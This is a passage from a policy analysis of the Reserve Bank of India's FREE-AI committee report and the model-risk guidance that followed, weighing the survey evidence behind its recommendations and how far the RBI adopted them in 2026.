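If 68 institutions were 85% of those surveyed, the survey would have had 80 participants, but it had 76. Alternatively, 68 institutions may have answered the question and 85% of them, or 58, said yes. This would not be unusual, since the RBI had noted in its 2024 *Report on Currency and Finance* that the number of respondents varied between questions in an earlier survey. In that case, at least 76% of the full sample wanted a framework. One of the two numbers could equally be a mistake. Under any of these readings, a large majority wanted a framework.

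Respondents mostly wanted clarity from a framework. In the interviews, they sought guidance on privacy, transparency, bias, the use of outside language models and cross-border data, with requirements proportionate to risk. A bank could therefore ask for a framework and still want light rules, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many banks wanted firm limits and how many wanted permission.

The barriers that institutions reported are more informative. They included a shortage of skilled people, high costs, poor data, too little computing power and legal uncertainty. Some institutions feared that whatever they bought would soon be obsolete. Smaller ones asked for low-cost, secure places to experiment before deployment. These answers solidly support the shared infrastructure the committee later recommended. They give less support to "Innovation over Restraint", because the only legal barrier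 mentioned was uncertainty, which a regulator can remove with clear rules, even strict ones.

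## The report of August 2025 and what the RBI did with it

The RBI published the committee's report on its website on 13 August 2025. *Highlights of RBI Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), a blog's summary of the central bank's annual report, gives the same day as the date of submission. If that is right, the committee missed its six-month deadline by at least eight days. Such a short delay would hardly matter, and the annual report may have used the publication date instead.

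The report only advises the RBI. Although the committee often wrote that institutions "must" do something, a bank would not break any rule by ignoring all 26 recommendations. The RBI has to write a recommendation into its own rules before banks have to follow it, and several recommendations also need money or computing power from the government. In its press release, the RBI summarised the report without accepting or rejecting any of it.

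### The sutras and the recommendations

The seven sutras are Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. Most would fit almost any code on AI, but two are more specific than their names suggest. People First gives humans the final authority and lets them override an AI system, and Accountability makes an institution responsible for what its system decides, however autonomously the system works.

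The committee then grouped its recommendations under six "pillars", three for promoting innovation and three for reducing risk:

| Pillar | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1–5 | Shared data, a sandbox for experiments, computing for small lenders |
| Policy | 6–9 | Consolidated AI guidance, leniency for first failures, a standing committee |
| Capacity | 10–13 | Training for boards, staff and regulators; prizes |
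| Governance | 14–17 | Board-approved AI policies, checks on models throughout their use |
| Protection | 18–22 | Consumer safeguards, adversarial testing, incident reporting |
| Assurance | 23–26 | Inventories of AI systems, audits, public disclosures |

Each side has thirteen recommendations. Regulators, the government and industry bodies would carry out most of the first thirteen, and regulated institutions most of the second. The committee marked only five of the 26 as short-term: the shared data, the sandbox, the standing committee, the inventories and the disclosures.

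### Four recommendations and the evidence for them

Recommendation 3 would help small lenders afford AI. The committee proposed "landing zones", ready-made computing environments that small institutions could pay for by use. The RBI, the rural development bank NABARD or the co-operative banks' umbrella organisations could host them. The committee also suggested that the RBI consider an initial fund of ₹50 billion for shared data and computing, plus ₹10 billion a year for five years. Small institutions had asked for this kind of help, but they had also reported a weak business case, and cheaper computing doesn't help a small bank that has little use for it. The committee published no costing for the fund. It also wanted to spend some of the money on quantum computing, although institutions had not reported lack of access to it as a barrier.

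The case for Recommendation 6 is better. In it, the committee asked regulators for a policy framework based on the sutras and suggested that the RBI issue a single AI guidance document for both regulated entities and fintechs. A large majority of survey respondents had wanted a framework, and the committee's review had found AI gaps across seven sets of rules. However, the committee also wanted regulators to "unlock restrictions" that hold back innovation, and its review gave little support for that, because every specific change it suggested to those rules would add to them rather than remove a restriction.

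Under Recommendation 14, each institution would adopt a board-approved AI policy and sort its AI uses by risk. For example, the Reserve Bank of India report rates summarising documents as low-risk, a customer chatbot or fraud detector as medium-risk, and credit underwriting as high-risk. Only about a third of survey respondents had any board-level framework, but it is unclear whether a policy would close that gap. The surveys also found that institutions were failing to monitor their models and keep logs, and a board can approve a good policy without changing either. The committee allowed institutions two to three years to bring in AI expertise, so some boards would approve a policy before they had anyone who could properly question it.

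Recommendation 22 is for an incident-reporting system modelled on aviation's. An institution would report what happened, where the AI system went wrong and how the institution responded. Regulators would combine the reports to find failures that recur across institutions. They might do this in an expanded version of the EmTech Repository, the existing database of new technologies. An institution that disclosed fully and corrected the problem in time would not face a penalty merely for reporting it, but would still have to compensate customers.

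Few institutions had a formal process for AI failures, which supports the reporting duty. The committee based the promise of leniency on the general argument that people report more when reporting is safe. The surveys did not show that fear of punishment keeps banks quiet. The argument is plausible, but a bank that doesn't monitor its models has little to report, even if the regulator is lenient.

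### From managing risk to promoting innovation

The committee attributed its emphasis on innovation to feedback, but that feedback did not justify ranking innovation above restraint. The committee gave a further argument in its chapter on benefits and risks, which lists "AI Inertia", the danger of not adopting AI, last among the risks.

The committee argued that criminals will use AI whatever banks do, and that AI is often the only effective defence. It added that people without credit histories may stay shut out of formal finance if lenders do not use AI to assess them through other records, such as utility payments. It also feared that the financial sector as a whole would become less competitive and efficient without AI.

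The report's most important step is probably its treatment of failure to adopt AI as a risk. The RBI had asked the committee to identify risks and recommend ways to mitigate them. Counting non-adoption as a risk makes promoting AI a form of mitigation, so the committee could recommend subsidies and prizes on those grounds.

The argument is reasonable for fraud and cyberattacks, where a bank faces an opponent who is also improving. It is weaker for lending, because nobody forces a bank to match a rival's credit model. The committee cited no evidence that AI lending had widened access to credit in India, and it acknowledged elsewhere that biased algorithms can worsen exclusion.

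The third sutra is also more modest than its title suggests. The committee wrote that responsible innovation should come before "cautionary restraint" when "all other things" are equal. Read literally, the principle applies only when two options are equally safe and fair, which can't happen often. Two of the recommendations go further in favoring innovation.

Under Recommendation 8, an institution's first failure should not automatically bring the full range of supervisory action if the institution has followed the prescribed safeguards, such as independent audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The institution would get a chance to fix the problem, but it would lose this leniency after repeated breaches, gross negligence or a failure to fix the problem. The committee reasoned that if regulators punish every error, developers will restrict their systems until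 the systems are no longer useful.

One AI failure can affect many people. A lender's biased model might refuse thousands of applicants before anyone notices, and this would formally count as a first failure. The committee would still have the institution compensate customers in every case. Compensation works for a stolen deposit, where the loss is a known sum, but a borrower who never learns why a lender refused a loan will struggle to prove any loss.

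Recommendation 7 would ease compliance for AI that brings in underserved customers. The committee gave the example of loans under ₹100,000, where it thought the duty to validate models could deter innovation. It wanted lenders who work on inclusion to innovate "without fear of regulatory/ supervisory action", provided they kept basic safeguards against discrimination and predatory lending. In its executive summary, the committee said this tolerance was for "low-risk" AI, but it classified credit underwriting as high-risk. Lenders would therefore use some of the least thoroughly checked credit models on first-time borrowers, who are among the people least able to contest a bad decision.

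### Objections from outside

An article from the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), a research institute under the finance ministry, calls the framework credible and places it between an innovation-first American approach and a safety-first European one. The first of the article's two criticisms is that the committee should have written separate recommendations for different kinds of institution, with specific guidance for small ones that cannot afford high compliance costs.

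The committee did offer small institutions some help. Besides the landing zones, it wanted industry bodies to build a testing toolkit and draft a model AI policy that small institutions could adapt. But these measures make the same duties easier to meet, whereas the article calls for duties designed for smaller institutions. The article weakens its case slightly by stating that no urban co-operative bank used AI, when 16 of those surveyed did.

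Its second complaint is that the committee gave the RBI too large a role, with control of both a standing committee and a possible AI institute. The article suggests involving the Financial Stability and Development Council, which brings together the finance ministry and the financial regulators. This is a good suggestion because it would give the insurance and securities regulators the voice they lacked on the committee. The committee had proposed including outside experts and financial firms on the standing committee, but it did not specifically list other regulators.

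### The draft guidance of June 2026

The RBI's first substantial rule-making after the report came ten months later, on 24 June 2026, when it published a draft of the *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) and invited comments until 24 July. The Department of Regulation handled the draft, and in the accompanying notice the RBI (2026) presented it as following both the August 2024 draft on credit models and the committee's report.

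The draft covers nearly every kind of institution the RBI regulates, down to the smallest co-operative banks, and almost any tool that affects a decision. Even a spreadsheet counts as a model if a lender uses it to set interest rates. An institution would list all its models and assign each a risk tier based on how much depends on it and how hard it is to understand. An important model, such as one that decides most of a bank's loans, would rank high even if it were simple. For AI, the institution would also consider how autonomous the model is. A board committee would approve the highest-risk models, and lower-level staff could approve the rest.

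A separate part of the draft covers AI and includes several of the committee's ideas. Institutions should red-team their models, particularly those that deal with customers or generate content. They should tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them switch to a human. They should also be able to turn a system off, which Business Today covered in *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The committee had recommended that institutions be able to shut down AI systems instantly if they threaten serious harm. None of these ideas was unique to the committee, and the RBI had planned to extend its rules beyond credit models before the committee reported, so it is hard to say how much of the draft is due to the report.

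The draft is softer in form than the 2024 draft, which required validation at least once a year. The new one lets each institution decide how often to repeat it. An institution may use a model that cannot be fully explained if it adds controls, such as closer monitoring or limits on the model's use. The RBI called the document "guidance" and used "should" almost throughout. The draft contains no penalties and no starting date, and the RBI's Directions, which are binding rules, override it where they conflict. Inspectors can still ask a bank why it departed from the guidance, so few banks are likely to treat it as optional.

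The draft's duties to disclose AI and offer a human apply to models that have an "interface" with customers. This plainly includes chatbots but does not seem to include credit models that work in the background, even though these can do customers far more harm. The draft requires more explainability from models with a significant effect on customers, but it does not require lenders to give the explanation to borrowers.

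Das's main worry from October 2024, dependence on a few suppliers, finally appears in the draft. Under the draft, institutions should consider the risk of relying on a limited number of model providers, including the risk that a provider's update changes how a model behaves. But each institution would make this assessment for itself, so the draft doesn't make anyone responsible for checking how many banks depend on the same company.

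One critic, who runs a technology company, complained that the draft overlooked AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The draft never mentions them, although the committee had discussed them at some length. The committee wanted institutions to define which tasks an AI system may perform alone and to keep humans involved in anything above low risk. The draft's provisions on autonomy, automated decisions and human override would still apply to most agents that a bank might use. But it has no specific rules on an agent's authority, such as how much money it may move or how it should deal with another company's agent.

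### Malhotra's case for adoption

While the RBI was preparing these controls, its governor was urging banks to use more AI. At a meeting in July 2026, Malhotra told the heads of state-owned and selected private banks to adopt it (Mirza, 2026, *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity*). On 11 August, he told FIBAC, a banking conference, that banks had to choose between shaping their use of AI and letting it shape them by default (ANI, 2026, *India Must Shape AI Journey*).

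The speech was close to the committee's view. Malhotra described AI as something to harness responsibly and "not merely as a risk to be contained", according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans humans would have turned down* (2026). IANS (2026) reported that he expected AI to improve credit delivery and speed up financial inclusion. He also said AI's success would depend on banks understanding the technology and remaining accountable, as reported in Free Press Journal's *RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra Says AI Success For Banks Depends On Accountability* (2026).

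The speech shows that the committee's preference for innovation had support at the top of the RBI a year after the report, though the report may have persuaded the speaker.

### The final guidance of December 2026

The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026, almost sixteen months after the committee's report. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), the guidance keeps the draft's main features: the wide range of institutions covered, the risk tiers, board committee approval of high-risk models, and the power of humans to suspend or deactivate AI. The RBI also refers to the FREE-AI report in the final guidance, which it had not done in the text of the June draft.

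It is still guidance, like the 2002 chapter it replaces. The EconoTimes account describes the human controls in some detail but does not mention agents, so the critic's complaint may well apply to the final version too.

The guidance largely meets the committee's recommendation on governing AI models and partly meets its recommendation on board-approved AI policies. Boards should approve a framework for managing the risks of all models, including AI, but the committee had wanted a policy that also covered ethics and liability. The guidance deals only with model risk, so it is not the single reference document proposed in Recommendation 6. It also applies only to regulated entities, so a fintech company outside that group would need other guidance.

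The June draft also omitted the committee's proposals to tolerate first failures and treat small loans more lightly. It called for institutions to review incidents internally, but did not create a system for reporting them to the RBI. The RBI could still adopt these ideas through its supervisory practice or in later rules.

EconoTimes reports that the RBI left open the possibility of further AI requirements but set no timetable. The June draft had linked such requirements to *Utkarsh 2029* (2026), the RBI's strategy for April 2026 to March 2029. The strategy's priorities include regulatory frameworks for AI and quantum computing, according to KNN India's *RBI Unveils ‘Utkarsh 2029’ Strategy To Strengthen Regulatory, Tech And Financial Ecosystem* (2026).

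### The other recommendations

The committee thought the RBI could open the sandbox within a year, by August 2026, and classed setting up the standing committee as short-term too. By early December 2026 there was no clear public sign of either, or of the ₹50 billion fund or the landing zones. The RBI may have begun work on some of them without announcing it.

The RBI published draft rules on data governance in July 2026. Under the draft, institutions would appoint data owners, stewards and custodians, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026). The rules overlap with Recommendation 15, on controlling data throughout its life, but the RBI might have written them without that recommendation, because banks need accurate records whether or not they use AI.

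Progress on the EmTech Repository has been slow. The committee wanted to expand it into a record of AI use, shared dependencies and failures across the sector. By 31 March 2026, nearly two years after its launch, only 33 regulated entities had joined, from 86 registrations, according to *Highlights of RBI Annual Report 2025-26*. In the RBI's 2025 survey, 127 institutions reported using or developing AI, so a repository with 33 members would miss most of them.

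The delay matters most for small lenders. Under the June draft, a co-operative bank that buys a fraud detector should validate it independently, even if the seller supplies a certificate. The RBI said that institutions should apply the guidance in proportion to their size and risk. But validation takes skilled people, and institutions had told the RBI they lacked them. There is still no sign of the toolkit the committee proposed to help them validate their systems.
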